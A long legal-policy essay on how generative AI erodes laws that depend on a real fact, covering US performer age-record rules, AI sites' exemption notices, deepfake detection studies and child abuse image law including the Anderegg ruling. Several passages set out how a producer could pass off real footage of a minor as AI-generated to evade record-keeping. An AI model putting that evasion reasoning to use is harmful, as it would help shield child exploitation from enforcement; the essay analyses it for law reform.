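# When generative AI removes the real-world fact a law depends on

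## How laws come to depend on a real-world fact

Many laws apply only when a particular fact is true, such as that a performer is an adult or that a bank customer is who she says she is. Officials and firms enforce these laws by checking evidence of the fact, usually a document or a recording. Generative AI, software that produces realistic text, images, sound and video on request, can fabricate that evidence. It can also produce the thing a law regulates without any person taking part.

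American pornography law gives a clear example. Section 2257 of title 18 of the U.S. Code requires anyone who produces a sexually explicit film to examine an identity document for every performer, keep a record of names and birth dates, and open that record to government inspection. An inspector can then compare a performer's date of birth with the date of filming. If a computer generated the film from a written description, there are no performers whose birth dates could be checked, and even an honest producer would have no records to show.

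### Harm, fact and proof

Inspectors check performers' birth dates to keep children out of pornography. The US Justice Department explained in the Federal Register in 2008 that children cannot give voluntary and knowing consent to perform in pornography, and that others often force them to, so it is critical to establish who each performer is and make sure that none is a minor.

That reasoning involves a harm, a fact and a proof. The harm is the sexual exploitation of a child. The fact is the performer's age, which stands in for the harm because it is far easier to establish. The proof is the identity card and the producer's record of it, which are all the inspector sees. Every proof also has a referent, the real person, act or event that people take it to represent, which in this case is the performer.

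Lawmakers also build rules this way in areas far from pornography. *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2022) collects cases in which legislatures punish harmless or nearly harmless conduct in order to reach something worse that is hard to prove. A blood alcohol limit of 0.08% stands in for dangerous driving, an age of consent for maturity, and possession of burglar's tools for burglary. The technique dates back at least to the time of Jeremy Bentham, who called such rules "presumed offences". He noted that English law punished people for scraping the owner's marks off shipwrecked goods, since hardly anyone but a thief would do this.

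A blood-alcohol limit has practical advantages. A prosecutor can prove a blood reading more easily than she can prove that a particular driver was dangerous, the police have less room for abuse, and drivers know where the line is. But the limit also catches the occasional driver who was safe above it. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, whose objection Bystranowski and Mungan report, thinks this drawback outweighs the advantages. He argues that if the stand-in makes guilt practically certain, the prosecutor could charge the real crime, and if it does not, the legislature has found a way around the ordinary standard of proof.

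That dispute is about how closely the fact tracks the harm. A good stand-in must also be easy for officials to check and hard for offenders to fake. Facts that leave physical traces tend to meet both requirements. Alcohol stays in the blood for hours, and a face in front of a lens leaves an image. Generative AI undermines the image as evidence, but not the blood test. This creates the reverse of the gap that troubles Moore, because the harm can now occur even when the proof is sound.

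### What kept the proof reliable

Lawmakers could take it for granted that a convincing film of a real person was difficult to fabricate, though no law made it so. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) calls this type of protection a "latent structural constraint", a difficulty that nobody designed and that follows from the state of technology, such as the difficulty of seeing into a closed bag from across the street. A fence, by contrast, is an explicit structural constraint, because somebody built it to keep people out. Surden argues that society relies on latent constraints much as it relies on law, and that policymakers often notice them only after a new technology has eroded them. He was writing about privacy and radio tags, but the difficulty of faking a face or a voice fits his description closely.

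A generative model learns statistical patterns from a very large collection of examples and produces new material that follows them. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture that matches a written request. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) explain in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* that such a model tends to produce average, indistinct faces when trained on pictures of many people, but can show a particular person in scenes that never happened if it is given enough pictures of them. Anyone can download and modify an open model, so a user can supply the extra pictures at home.

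The best-known product of generative AI is the deepfake, a realistic image, video or audio clip, made or altered by AI, that falsely appears to show a real person or event. The word comes from a Reddit user who put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos in 2017. Rothman's *Reframing Deepfakes* (2026) shows that legal definitions still differ. Some require that the fake be likely to deceive, while others require only that it show an identifiable person. In December 2025, New York replaced the first requirement with the second in its law on replicas of the dead. The European Union's AI Act also counts fakes of objects, places and events as deepfakes, while most American law is about people.

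Forgery is much older than generative AI, and people were doctoring photographs long before Photoshop. But fakes now take less skill and money to make, and one person can produce many more of them. Earlier face-swapping tools required real technical ability, whereas by 2024, according to Bariach and colleagues, any literate person with internet access and a little source material could make a fake. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used three freely available models to generate 1,626 five-second clips of people speaking in public. On a single high-end processor, each clip took about 33 minutes with the slowest model and three minutes with the fastest. The whole batch took about 440 processor-hours, or roughly six days on their three processors.

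In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each of everyday scenes, half filmed with cameras and half made with the AI generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants correctly identified 62.5% of the clips as real or generated, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On average, they also overestimated their own ranking by 12.8 percentile points. The data date from November 2025, and newer generators have appeared since.

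People's ability to spot AI-generated media varies considerably with the medium and the generator. Viewers in the *DF26* study, mostly students at technical universities, caught 52.6% of the generated speakers and recognised 76.0% of the real ones. They called clips from one model, which builds its video outward from the first frame of a real one, fake 25.2% of the time, barely more often than they called real clips fake (24.0%). Portraits are easier to judge. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the 1,667 human participants correctly identified 84.7% of AI images made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, also found that people did better than chance with both faces and voices. People can therefore still detect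 some fakes, but a rule that depends on an ordinary viewer spotting them is already unreliable for video.

Detection software is not yet a safe substitute. Shykula and colleagues tested nine automatic detectors, all trained on an older collection of face swaps. The best averaged 72.7 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, and several did no better than guessing. Retraining the best detector on clips from one newer model raised its score above 93 on three of the four commercial generators, but retraining it on clips from a different model made it slightly worse overall. Detectors can catch up with newer generators, but only if someone keeps retraining them on the right examples.

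### Three ways for the check to fail

People can use generative AI to defeat a law that depends on a real-world fact by forging evidence of that fact. The law still depends on what is true, and there is still a right answer, but someone has fabricated the evidence people check. Criminals, for instance, have cloned a person's voice to convince his family that he is in danger and needs money.

In other cases the output shows a real, identifiable person who took no part in making it. Pupils have used AI to put a classmate into pornographic images she never posed for.

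Sometimes an AI-generated performer corresponds to no real person. For example, Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actor" whose makers presented her in 2025, speaks and shows emotion in short clips.

The category depends on which fact the law requires, so the same file can fall into different categories in different settings. A generated face in an advertisement depicts no real person. The same face shown to a bank's camera is a forged proof, because a real individual is opening the account and the bank has to find out who. Consent also makes the categories harder to separate. Rothman discusses *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a New York case in which two voice actors recorded samples on the understanding that they were for research only, and the company went on to sell clones of their voices. The actors took part in the recordings, but not in the speech later generated with the clones.

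Each failure needs its own remedy. Better checking can defeat a forged proof because the truth can still be found. The family can hang up and call the relative back. When an image shows an uninvolved person, checking whether it is authentic does little to address the harm. As Rothman observes, a person whom others place in pornography suffers humiliation and loss of dignity even if every viewer knows the image is fake. The relevant fact is whether she gave permission, and an enforcer can still ask her.

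If a film has no real performers, even a flawless detector would only confirm what the producer may readily admit. Lawmakers then have to decide what the rule was for. If it existed only to protect performers, it can lapse, but if it also served the public, they need to define the harm to the public separately. Rothman takes roughly this position on what she calls fictional deepfakes, arguing that the law should regulate them when they deceive people into believing they show a real person and otherwise generally leave them alone.

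### Four redesigns and how to judge them

Legislatures, regulators and courts have mostly reached for one of four repairs, sometimes combining them.

An appearance-based definition extends the law to whatever looks real, whether or not a real person or event lies behind it, so it can cover a film with no performers. Its weakness is over-inclusion, which critics also find in proxy crimes generally, and it is likely to cover fiction and satire. Sobel (2024), in *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, makes the more basic objection that legislators and jurists usually treat a generated image as if it carried the same information as the photograph it resembles, when it is not a photograph and may not even be presented as one.

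A process-based duty requires a firm to take set steps, such as assessing a risk, testing a product, removing material or keeping records. The firm's guilt depends on whether it took those steps, not on the underlying fact. The performer-records law already works partly this way, since a producer who keeps no records commits an offence even if every performer was an adult.

A provenance mandate requires content, or the device or model that made it, to carry a record of its origin, so the enforcer can read the record instead of judging the picture by eye. A liability shift moves the loss from the deceived person to a party better placed to prevent the fraud, such as a bank, but does not itself stop the deception.

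The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects similar changes even in the courts, which have long assumed that recordings are broadly reliable. It lists new norms for authenticating evidence, technical watermarks, and perhaps rebuttable presumptions about synthetic content, which are assumptions that hold unless a party disproves them. The firm is confident that the law will adapt because it always does. That may be true, but it doesn't help in choosing between the options.

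A better test is whether the new rule would still work if nobody could tell real from generated. This assumption is deliberately harsh. It is somewhat more pessimistic than the evidence on portraits supports, but about right for the hardest clips in *DF26*. A duty to remove "obvious fakes" fails this test, while a rule that shifts liability to the bank can pass, because the bank owes the money however good the fake was.

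It also matters who is harmed by errors. Suppose an inspector as accurate as the *DF26* viewers checks 1,000 clips, of which 50 are generated. She will catch about 26 of the fakes and miss 24. She will also reject about 228 genuine clips, so about nine in ten of her rejections will be wrong. Each wrong rejection leaves an honest person with a blocked account or a disbelieved recording. A stricter check catches more fakes but usually rejects more genuine clips too. A rule that seems to place little burden on the regulator may only have shifted that burden to the people wrongly rejected.

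Whether firms comply with a rule and whether the rule reduces harm require separate evidence. Inspection reports and audits can show that firms carry out the required steps or attach the required labels. Showing that fewer people lose money or appear in images they never agreed to requires figures on those harms from before and after the rule, and some way of ruling out other causes.

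## Age records for performers in sexual films

Congress passed section 2257 in 1988 because police officers could not tell by sight whether a performer was a child. Two years earlier, the Attorney General's Commission on Pornography had reported that producers sought out young-looking performers, which made suspected child pornography nearly impossible to investigate. Judge Chagares (2020) recounts this history in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Attorney General United States of America*. Making child pornography was already a crime, but the new law required producers to keep records of performers' ages so that officers could check them.

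### What a producer must do

The law defines "producer" broadly. A primary producer films or photographs the performers, or makes a digitally manipulated image of them. A secondary producer publishes or reissues the result, or manages the sexual content of a website that shows it. The law exempts film laboratories, distributors that do nothing else with the material, and web hosts that neither select nor alter what users post.

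Before filming, the primary producer must examine government-issued identification that shows the performer's photograph, name and date of birth. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Child Protection Restoration and Penalties Enhancement Act of 1990* (2017), this can be a document such as a passport, a driver's license or a green card, if it is valid on the day of production. A foreign document counts only if the performer is a foreign citizen and both the performer and the producer are outside the United States.

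The producer then records the performer's legal name, date of birth and every other name she has used, along with the date of production. He keeps a copy of her identity card and a copy of the film. The Department of Justice's *Inspection of Records Relating to Depiction of Sexually Explicit Performances* (2005) explains that identity records are meaningless unless an inspector can compare them with the film. The producer must index the records by alias and by title, store them apart from his other papers, and keep them for seven years. A secondary producer can rely on copies from the primary producer. Those copies may omit the performer's home address but must include her identity card number.

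Every copy of the film must carry a label giving the street address where the records are kept. On a website, the label goes on every page that shows the material. The regulations allow investigators to inspect the records unannounced up to once every four months, or more often if they suspect a violation. Under the U.S. Code, a first offence carries up to five years in prison and a repeat offence between two and ten.

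In 2006 Congress added section 2257A, which imposes similar duties for simulated sex. The Department of Justice gave two reasons in its 2008 rule: making a simulated scene can harm a child, and producers often release a soft-core cut of an explicit film more widely than the original. The usual maximum penalty is one year in prison. A commercial studio can avoid the detailed rules by certifying to the Attorney General that it already collects performers' names, addresses and birth dates, for instance under tax and labour law. A scene counts as simulated if a reasonable viewer would believe that the performers really had sex, which is close to a definition based on appearance but still requires performers.

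### The lawsuits

Producers have challenged the law in court since the 1990s. Their longest case began in 2009, when the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, sued with artists, educators and others. According to the association's *Long-Running 2257 Legal Battle Over as FSC Declares Victory* (2021), FBI agents had raided more than thirty adult businesses in 2005 and 2006, looking for record-keeping violations.

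In 2016 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that warrantless inspections violate the Fourth Amendment. It also held that the law regulates speech by its content, so the government had to meet strict scrutiny, which means showing that no less restrictive rule would protect children as well. The Department of Justice (2016) told Congress that the inspection ruling would have limited practical effect, in part because no inspection programme had existed since 2008.

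The government then conceded that a clearly visible performer aged thirty or over could not reasonably pass for a child, and this decided much of the case. The evidence showed that eight of the plaintiffs used many performers of that age. It did not include the ages of two other plaintiffs' performers, but the government had the burden of proof, and Chagares concluded that the law was unconstitutional as applied to all ten. The court refused to strike it down for everyone else. The Department of Justice (2021) decided not to appeal because the law still fully covered the commercial pornography industry.

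It is disputed whether the records protect children. In *The Free Speech Fight Against 2257 Regulations*, the Free Speech Coalition argues that a record-keeping rule does not deter child pornographers and mostly exposes honest producers to prosecution for filing errors. The association has an obvious interest in opposing the rule, but it is right that a man who knowingly films a child is unlikely to file her identity card. The Department of Justice argues that the rule shuts producers without records out of the commercial market, because publishers must see the records before they reissue a film. There was no inspection programme between 2008 and 2016, so enforcement in those years is little evidence for either side. Commercial pressure may now matter more than inspections. The Free Speech Coalition still advises producers to keep records, partly because anyone who buys or licenses their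 films will want them.

### Three films under the statute

Suppose a studio films two adults having sex. The producer examines their driver's licenses, copies them and notes the date. As Congress intended, an inspector can later compare the face on each license with a face on the screen and check that each performer had turned eighteen by the date of production.

If the studio uses software to replace one performer's face with an invented one, the producer still needs the same records, because the statute covers a "digitally- or computer-manipulated image of an actual human being". But the photograph on the performer's license no longer matches any face on the screen. The regulations require the producer to keep a copy of the depiction and do not expressly require him to keep the unaltered footage. Without that footage, the inspector has to take the producer's word that the license belongs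 to the person whose body appears in the film.

The new face might instead belong to a real woman who was never on the set. The U.S. Code defines a performer to include "any person portrayed" in sexually explicit conduct, which, read literally, includes her. The definition of producing also covers someone who manipulates an image at home without hiring anyone. On this reading, someone who puts an actress's face into a pornographic clip commits a records offence because he never checked her identification. A court might reject this argument because she did not engage in the conduct. Even if a court accepted it, the offence would be his failure to keep records, and her lack of consent would be a matter for other laws.

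In the third film, a model generates the whole scene from a typed description, so the producer has no performer to keep records on. The statute is slightly ambiguous here because it covers a plain "digital image" as well as a manipulated image of an actual human being. But it requires records about performers, and a performer is a person. The regulations remove most of the remaining doubt because they define both primary and secondary producers by reference to "an actual human being". The government's continuously updated online edition, eCFR's *Title 28* (2026), still had that wording in June 2026.

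In 2003 Congress added "computer generated image" to the record-keeping law's definition of producing. When the Justice Department proposed matching regulations, two commenters objected that the government could restrict only depictions of actual people, citing a 2002 Supreme Court decision on virtual child pornography. The Department disagreed with their reading of the decision but changed the rule. Its 2005 rule covers people who digitally manipulate images of real human beings but excludes those who generate images that depict no real person. Congress adopted similar wording in 2006.

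The Department's example of an image that shows no real person was a cartoon. No inspector would confuse a cartoon with a filmed performer, so in 2005 the exclusion took almost no effort to enforce. The same wording now excludes generated video that many viewers mistake for real footage.

The statute is harder to apply when someone has adapted a model with photographs of a particular person. It has no test for whether the output is a manipulated image of her or a new image that happens to resemble her. *Complaint and Petition for Damages*, from an Arizona lawsuit, alleges that a service called AI ModelForge teaches customers to build "AI influencers" from real women who know nothing about it. If that is true, an audience could see a character with an invented name and assume that no real woman was involved.

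### How AI services claim to be exempt

Adult AI services generally deal with section 2257 in a short notice. Caveduck's *18 U.S.C. 2257 Exemption* (2025) states that AI generates all of its content, that no real people are portrayed or take part, and that the law is "therefore not applicable". OurDream.ai's *Federal Labeling and Record-Keeping Law* (2024) uses almost the same words.

These notices are not part of an official procedure, though they resemble one. The Code of Federal Regulations allows a producer to attach an exemption statement to a film only on the basis of dates, for example because the explicit material was made before July 1995. It provides no exemption for generated content. An AI service that posts a notice is asserting that the law never applied to it, and the regulations assign no official to review that assertion.

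Some services are more careful. EverAI's *Content Removal Policy* (2025), which covers the companion site candy.ai, describes all content as AI-generated but explains what happens if a character unintentionally resembles a real person. CherryFans' *18 U.S.C. § 2257 Compliance Statement* (2026), a draft for a service that had not yet launched, states that American courts have not definitively decided how the law applies to fully generated images. CherryFans says it will record the model, prompts and date for each image, and will remove any character who could be taken for a minor.

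That last safeguard relies on judging age by appearance, the method that had failed the police before 1988. There is no other way to judge an invented character's age, because she has only an apparent one. But if someone passes off a real performer as AI-generated, this method can fail as it did before.

### Testing a false claim

A producer could film a seventeen-year-old, keep no age records, and post the footage on a site that gives no address for an investigator to visit, under a notice that everything on the site is AI-generated. Normally the missing records would be enough to convict him, because nobody would dispute that a person had performed. But if he denies that anyone performed, the prosecutor has to prove that he filmed a real person.

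The footage may not settle the question, since neither viewers nor detection software can reliably tell generated video from real. An investigator also needs a judge's approval to search the producer's computers. The Free Speech Coalition reads the 2016 ruling as requiring a warrant based on probable cause, while the Department of Justice expected that it could resume inspections with administrative warrants, which are usually easier to obtain.

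Once an investigator has a warrant, the best evidence is likely to be original camera files, messages arranging the shoot, or payments to the performer. She could also ask the producer to generate the scene again, since the same model, settings, prompt and starting noise will often give much the same result. A producer who saved all of these could clear himself quickly. But if he could not reproduce the scene, that would prove little, because section 2257 does not require him to save anything about how he generated it, and the company that ran the model may have withdrawn it.

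Even an accurate log could mislead her. Some generators accept video as well as text, so the producer could feed in the real footage and get back a restyled version, while the log correctly recorded the model, prompt and date. Legally, the result would still be a manipulated image of an actual human being. The log would reveal this only if it also included any pictures or footage he put in.

The false notice also defeats the commercial check. A website that accepts a filmed clip has to obtain the performer's records, but it has no reason to ask for them if it believes the clip is generated.

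The original 1988 law shifted part of the burden of proof to producers. If a producer on trial for using a minor had failed to keep the required records, the court would presume that the performer was a minor unless the producer showed otherwise. Congress repealed that presumption in 1990. A modern version could presume that a realistic sexual film depicts a real person unless its maker can show how he generated it. This would work even if nobody could tell real footage from generated footage, because the maker is the person best placed to keep the files used to generate the film. But the presumption would also count against honest makers who had deleted their files. And because it would apply only to sexual images, a court would probably subject it to the same strict scrutiny as section 2257.

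### Private rules

Payment companies and adult platforms impose their own conditions, and a site that loses card payments loses much of its income. Since 2021, Mastercard has required adult sites on its network to document the age and consent of the people they show. Like section 2257, this rule leaves a gap when a scene shows no real person. A processor can avoid the problem by refusing all generated sexual material. Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models, lost its card processing in 2025 because it allowed such material. Refusal spares the processor from having to tell real material from generated material, but it also shuts out lawful work that involves no performer.

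The adult platform iWantEmpire sets a narrower rule in *AI-Generated and Animated Content* (2025). A generated character must resemble either the account owner or a performer whose identity the platform has verified, and no one else. The character also needs a profile and a stage name that begins with "AI" or "Animated".

This rule ties each generated character to a real adult whose documents someone has checked. It also makes some false labels harmless. If an account owner uploads real footage of herself and calls it generated, the platform has already verified her. The rule does not help when a producer films a minor and puts a verified adult's face over the minor's, because the visible face will match the documents on file.

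## The ban on child abuse images and the requirement of a real child

The performer-records law exists to help officers enforce a much more serious prohibition, the ban on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which American statutes still call child pornography. That ban also depends on a real person, but this requirement would be harder for lawmakers to remove. Congress can rewrite the definition of a performer, but the requirement of a real child comes from the Supreme Court's reading of the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which no ordinary statute can override. The British Parliament, which faces no such limit, dropped the requirement for photograph-like images in 1994.

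### Why the American ban needs a child

Judge Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, traces the rule through a line of Supreme Court cases that begins with adult pornography. The First Amendment does not protect obscene works, so states may ban their sale. Under the test that the Court settled in 1973, a work is obscene only if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by the standards of the community, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), Georgia had convicted a man of possessing three reels of obscene film that police found in his house. The Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for keeping obscene material at home.

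*New York v. Ferber* (1982) created a separate rule for sexual images of children. The defendant had sold an undercover officer two sexual films of young boys. New York banned such films whether or not they were obscene, and the Court upheld the ban because of the harm to the children filmed. It reasoned that a film is a permanent record of the child's abuse, that circulating it adds to the injury, and that sales give producers a motive to abuse more children. The Court also thought such films had slight value at most.

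*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended the rule to possession at home. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in Osborne's house, and he relied on *Stanley*. The Court rejected that argument because Ohio wanted to shrink the market that gave people a reason to exploit children, whereas Georgia had wanted to protect the viewer's mind. The Court accepted that punishing possession could help shrink that market. It also noted evidence that abusers show such pictures to other children to draw them into sex.

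The exception to free speech therefore rests mainly on the abuse of a child in making the picture, so a prosecutor has to establish that the picture shows a real child. For most of the twentieth century the picture itself proved this, since hardly anyone could produce a convincing photograph of a child who did not exist.

### Virtual images and obscenity

By 1996 Congress expected computers to change that. The Child Pornography Prevention Act extended the federal ban to any image that "is, or appears to be," of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, so prosecutors no longer had to show that the child existed. The Free Speech Coalition challenged the law and won. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, Kennedy (2002) wrote for the Supreme Court that virtual images have no intrinsic link to the abuse of children, so the reasoning of *Ferber* and *Osborne* did not cover them. The law also reached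 well beyond obscenity. Kennedy's examples of the speech it put at risk included film versions of *Romeo and Juliet*.

Congress tried again in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which added section 1466A to title 18 of the U.S. Code. The section bans obscene visual depictions of any kind, including drawings and computer-generated images, that show a minor in sexually explicit conduct. It expressly does not require that the minor exist, so a prosecutor only has to persuade a jury that the image shows a minor in such conduct and is obscene, along with the offense's other elements. Producing, distributing or receiving such an image carries five to twenty years in prison, and possessing one usually carries up to ten.

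Courts have mostly upheld that exchange. A jury convicted Eddie Seaton of receiving three obscene anime images, and he objected that they showed nobody real. The Eighth Circuit answered in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025) that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images of children, real or fictional. In March 2026, his lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). But Seaton was convicted of receiving the images, and the Supreme Court has never extended *Stanley* to receiving obscenity, so his case did not decide whether the government can punish a person simply for keeping such an image at home.

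### *United States v. Anderegg*

Steven Anderegg's case did raise that question. In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated sexual images of children, and police traced the account to Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. The government charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring such images to a child under sixteen. When the Justice Department announced the case in 2024, it said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". Prosecutors were more cautious in the charges, which they based on obscenity law, and they conceded on appeal that the images did not show an actual child and that nobody could link them to one.

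The district judge dismissed the possession count in February 2025 and kept the other three. The government appealed the dismissal, and a three-judge panel of the Seventh Circuit unanimously affirmed it on 25 August 2026.

The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet, which brought his conduct within Congress's power over commerce. Lee answered that Stanley's film reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government had also conceded at the hearing that it would rely solely on possession at home. Its second argument was that *Stanley* covers only obscenity involving adults. Lee found no such limit, because the 1969 decision depended on where Stanley kept the films, not on what they showed.

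So the government needed a reason strong enough to override *Stanley*, like the one Ohio had in *Osborne*. It offered four, but the Supreme Court had rejected all of them in 2002.

One was grooming, since abusers can show children generated images to persuade them that sex with adults is acceptable. Lee agreed that abusers use obscene images this way and thought realistic ones might be more dangerous than the cartoons the Court had in mind in 2002. But Kennedy had ruled that the government cannot ban speech just because it makes a crime more likely "at some indefinite future time".

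The government also argued that people who look at such images may come to see sex with children as normal, which would endanger real children. The 2002 decision did not entirely rule out this argument, because Kennedy had asked for "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse. According to Lee, the government restated its old case without new support. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2021 that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. Its 2012 report, however, described most research as suggesting that viewing does not cause people to commit sex offences in the absence of other risk factors. The 43.9% figure does not establish that viewing causes abuse, because a third factor could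 lead the same people both to collect images and to abuse children, and because the figure comes from offenders who possessed images of real children.

The government also argued that banning virtual images would help shrink the market for real ones. Kennedy found this implausible. He reasoned that if buyers treated the two as interchangeable, few producers would risk prison by abusing real children, and virtual images would drive out the real ones. His argument is persuasive only if buyers do not care whether the child is real, and some may care.

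Finally, the government warned that generated images are becoming so realistic that it may be unable to prove that a real image is real, and that police will spend their time looking for children who do not exist. Lee admitted to "some misgivings" about applying the 2002 decision to modern technology, but he held that the Supreme Court had rejected the same argument then, and that lower courts must follow its decisions whether or not they agree with them.

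The ruling gives limited protection, because a person who keeps such an image has usually either generated or received it, and can still be prosecuted for that. Anderegg still faces trial for production, distribution and transfer, and the district judge refused to extend the *Stanley* right to production. Seaton's conviction shows that receipt is still a crime. The protection also applies only in the home. The National Association of Attorneys General, in *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), describes *United States v. Yener*, in which a federal court in Florida followed the Anderegg district court's reasoning but let a possession charge stand. Officers had found Yener's images in a storage unit and on a phone he was carrying in a diner, and the judge declined to treat a phone outside the home as if it were the home.

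Lee also wrote a concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined, asking the Supreme Court for "additional guidance" if a suitable case arises. In it he raised a point that the government had not argued. Researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If demand for generated images creates demand for real ones to train on, then virtual images are linked to the abuse of real children, and the reasoning of *Osborne* might apply. But the presence of abuse images in a vast training set does not show that anyone abused a child to supply them, and Lee accepted that the record in Anderegg's case was too thin to decide the question.

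Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, have also called on the Supreme Court to act. Lyons (2026) argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the justices of 2002 could not have imagined AI-generated abuse images at scale, and that their reasoning at least deserves another look. Calvert (2026) wrote in November, in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, that the ruling shows the Court needs to clarify the law. The government ordinarily has 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear a case, which here meant until 23 November 2026. A justice can add up to 60 days, and a timely request for rehearing restarts the 90 days.

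### Altered pictures of real children

Anderegg's case is unusual because it involved no real child. According to *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, a 2025 Tech Policy Press article, most of the other federal AI prosecutions its author had seen involved altered images of real children.

Federal law treats an image made or altered to show an identifiable minor in sexually explicit conduct as child pornography, so the prosecutor does not have to prove obscenity. Lawyers call these "morphed" images. The Supreme Court did not rule on this part of the law in 2002 because the Free Speech Coalition had not challenged it. But Justice Kennedy noted that morphed images "implicate the interests of real children" and are in that respect closer to the films in *Ferber*. Federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions for them. In *United States v. Mecham*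 (2020), for example, the Fifth Circuit reasoned that a morphed image can damage a child's reputation and emotional well-being even though nobody abused her to make it.

The reason for banning an altered school photograph is different, because the photograph does not record abuse as the films in *Ferber* did. The girl in it may not know about it until her classmates pass it around. She suffers because other people see her in it, much as adults suffer from sexual deepfakes. But a prosecutor can still name a real child, and courts have found that sufficient. *Stanley* does not help the defendant either, since Mecham's conviction was for possession.

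The law is less clear when a generated child merely resembles a real one. Under the statute, a child is identifiable if a viewer could recognise her as an actual person by her face, likeness or some other distinguishing feature, and the prosecutor does not have to establish her name. This test works for a picture of a neighbour's daughter. But image generators learn from pictures of real people, so a face that belongs to nobody may still draw on pictures of many children. The National Association of Attorneys General regards it as an open question whether such an image could identifiably depict an existing child.

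### Finding files and finding children

Platforms find child abuse images long before a case reaches court, largely by matching files against known images. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from each file and compares it with the hashes of files that analysts have already confirmed as abuse. A cryptographic hash no longer matches if a single pixel changes. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, still matches after resizing or filtering, but produces slightly more false matches.

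Both methods look for copies, which worked well because offenders mostly shared files that the police had already catalogued. A newly generated image is not a copy of anything, so a platform has to rely on software that judges the picture's content or on a person who looks at it, either of which is slower or less certain than a match.

Investigators then have to work out who the child is and whether she is still in danger. They can spend days searching an unfamiliar picture for clues to where it was taken, and if the child does not exist, they lose time they could have spent helping a real one. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of suspected abuse images in the United States, has warned that generated images strain police resources and make real victims harder to identify. Mistaking a real picture for a generated one is worse, because an analyst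 may stop looking for a child who needs help. Campaigners have pointed out that offenders may disguise pictures of real abuse as computer-generated ones.

It is hard to say how common generated images are. NCMEC's CyberTipline received about 36.2 million reports in 2023, of which roughly 4,700, or about one in 7,700, involved generative AI. The National Association of Attorneys General says that the number involving generative AI had reached 400,000 by 2025, and that NCMEC considered more than 182,000 reports actionable. These figures count reports, not generated images, and a report may concern a typed request for an image or a user's attempt to upload a known picture of real abuse to a chatbot. Google reported more than 600 such uploads in 2024.

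Some of the increase also reflects closer attention by companies. The REPORT Act of 2024 widened their duty to report, and in one period of 2025 OpenAI sent about 80 times as many reports as in the same period a year earlier. But NCMEC's figures don't include images that stay on private computers, where no company can see them.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images online and has them taken down, reported in January 2026 that it had found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Its analysts judged each video criminal under British law, which does not require a real child. The total depends partly on where they looked, but extra searching alone is unlikely to explain so steep a rise.

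### When nobody can prove that the child is real

Two Supreme Court justices foresaw the prosecutors' difficulty in 2002. Justice O'Connor expected that technology would soon make the ban on real images nearly impossible to enforce. Justice Thomas agreed with the majority that the 1996 law was unconstitutional, but wrote that the government might have a compelling reason to ban "some narrow category" of lawful images as well if offenders began to escape conviction because it could not prove that a child was real. Lee suggested in his concurrence that, according to some experts, this may now be happening.

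The argument is that a prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the child in an image is real. If experts cannot tell, a conscientious jury has to acquit, and the children *Ferber* was meant to protect lose that protection. Kennedy answered that the government "may not suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech". If it could, officials could ban any lawful thing that resembled an illegal one, and they could ban more as the resemblance improved.

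American prosecutors are probably not yet in the position Thomas described. Even one catalogued image of a known victim in a collection can support a conviction. Camera files and messages may show where a new picture came from, as they may when a producer falsely labels an adult film as AI-generated. If an image is obscene, the government can charge production, distribution or receipt under section 1466A without proving that the child is real. The clearest gap is in cases where someone keeps unfamiliar images at home and has left no trace of how he obtained them. That gap will grow as known images make up a smaller share of what offenders collect, but the ban is still far from collapsing.

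Kennedy's answer is also weaker in a case like Anderegg's than it was in 2002. The 1996 law threatened serious films. An obscene image by definition has no serious value, and the government can already punish people for selling, sending or transporting it. A narrow exception to *Stanley* for obscene, realistic images of children would therefore suppress very little that anyone would want to defend, and Kennedy's decision could stand for everything else. But the exception would breach the principle that the state does not police what people look at in private. The Seventh Circuit had no power to create such an exception, but the Supreme Court does.

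Congress has also moved the burden of proof to the defendant. Since 2003 the federal definition of child pornography has included computer images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real minor, and a defendant can escape conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to produce them. A rule of this kind would work even if no expert could tell real images from generated ones. But it is harsh on anyone who did not make the image himself. Justice Kennedy warned in 2002, of an earlier version of the defence, that such a person may have no way of showing whether the people in the image exist.

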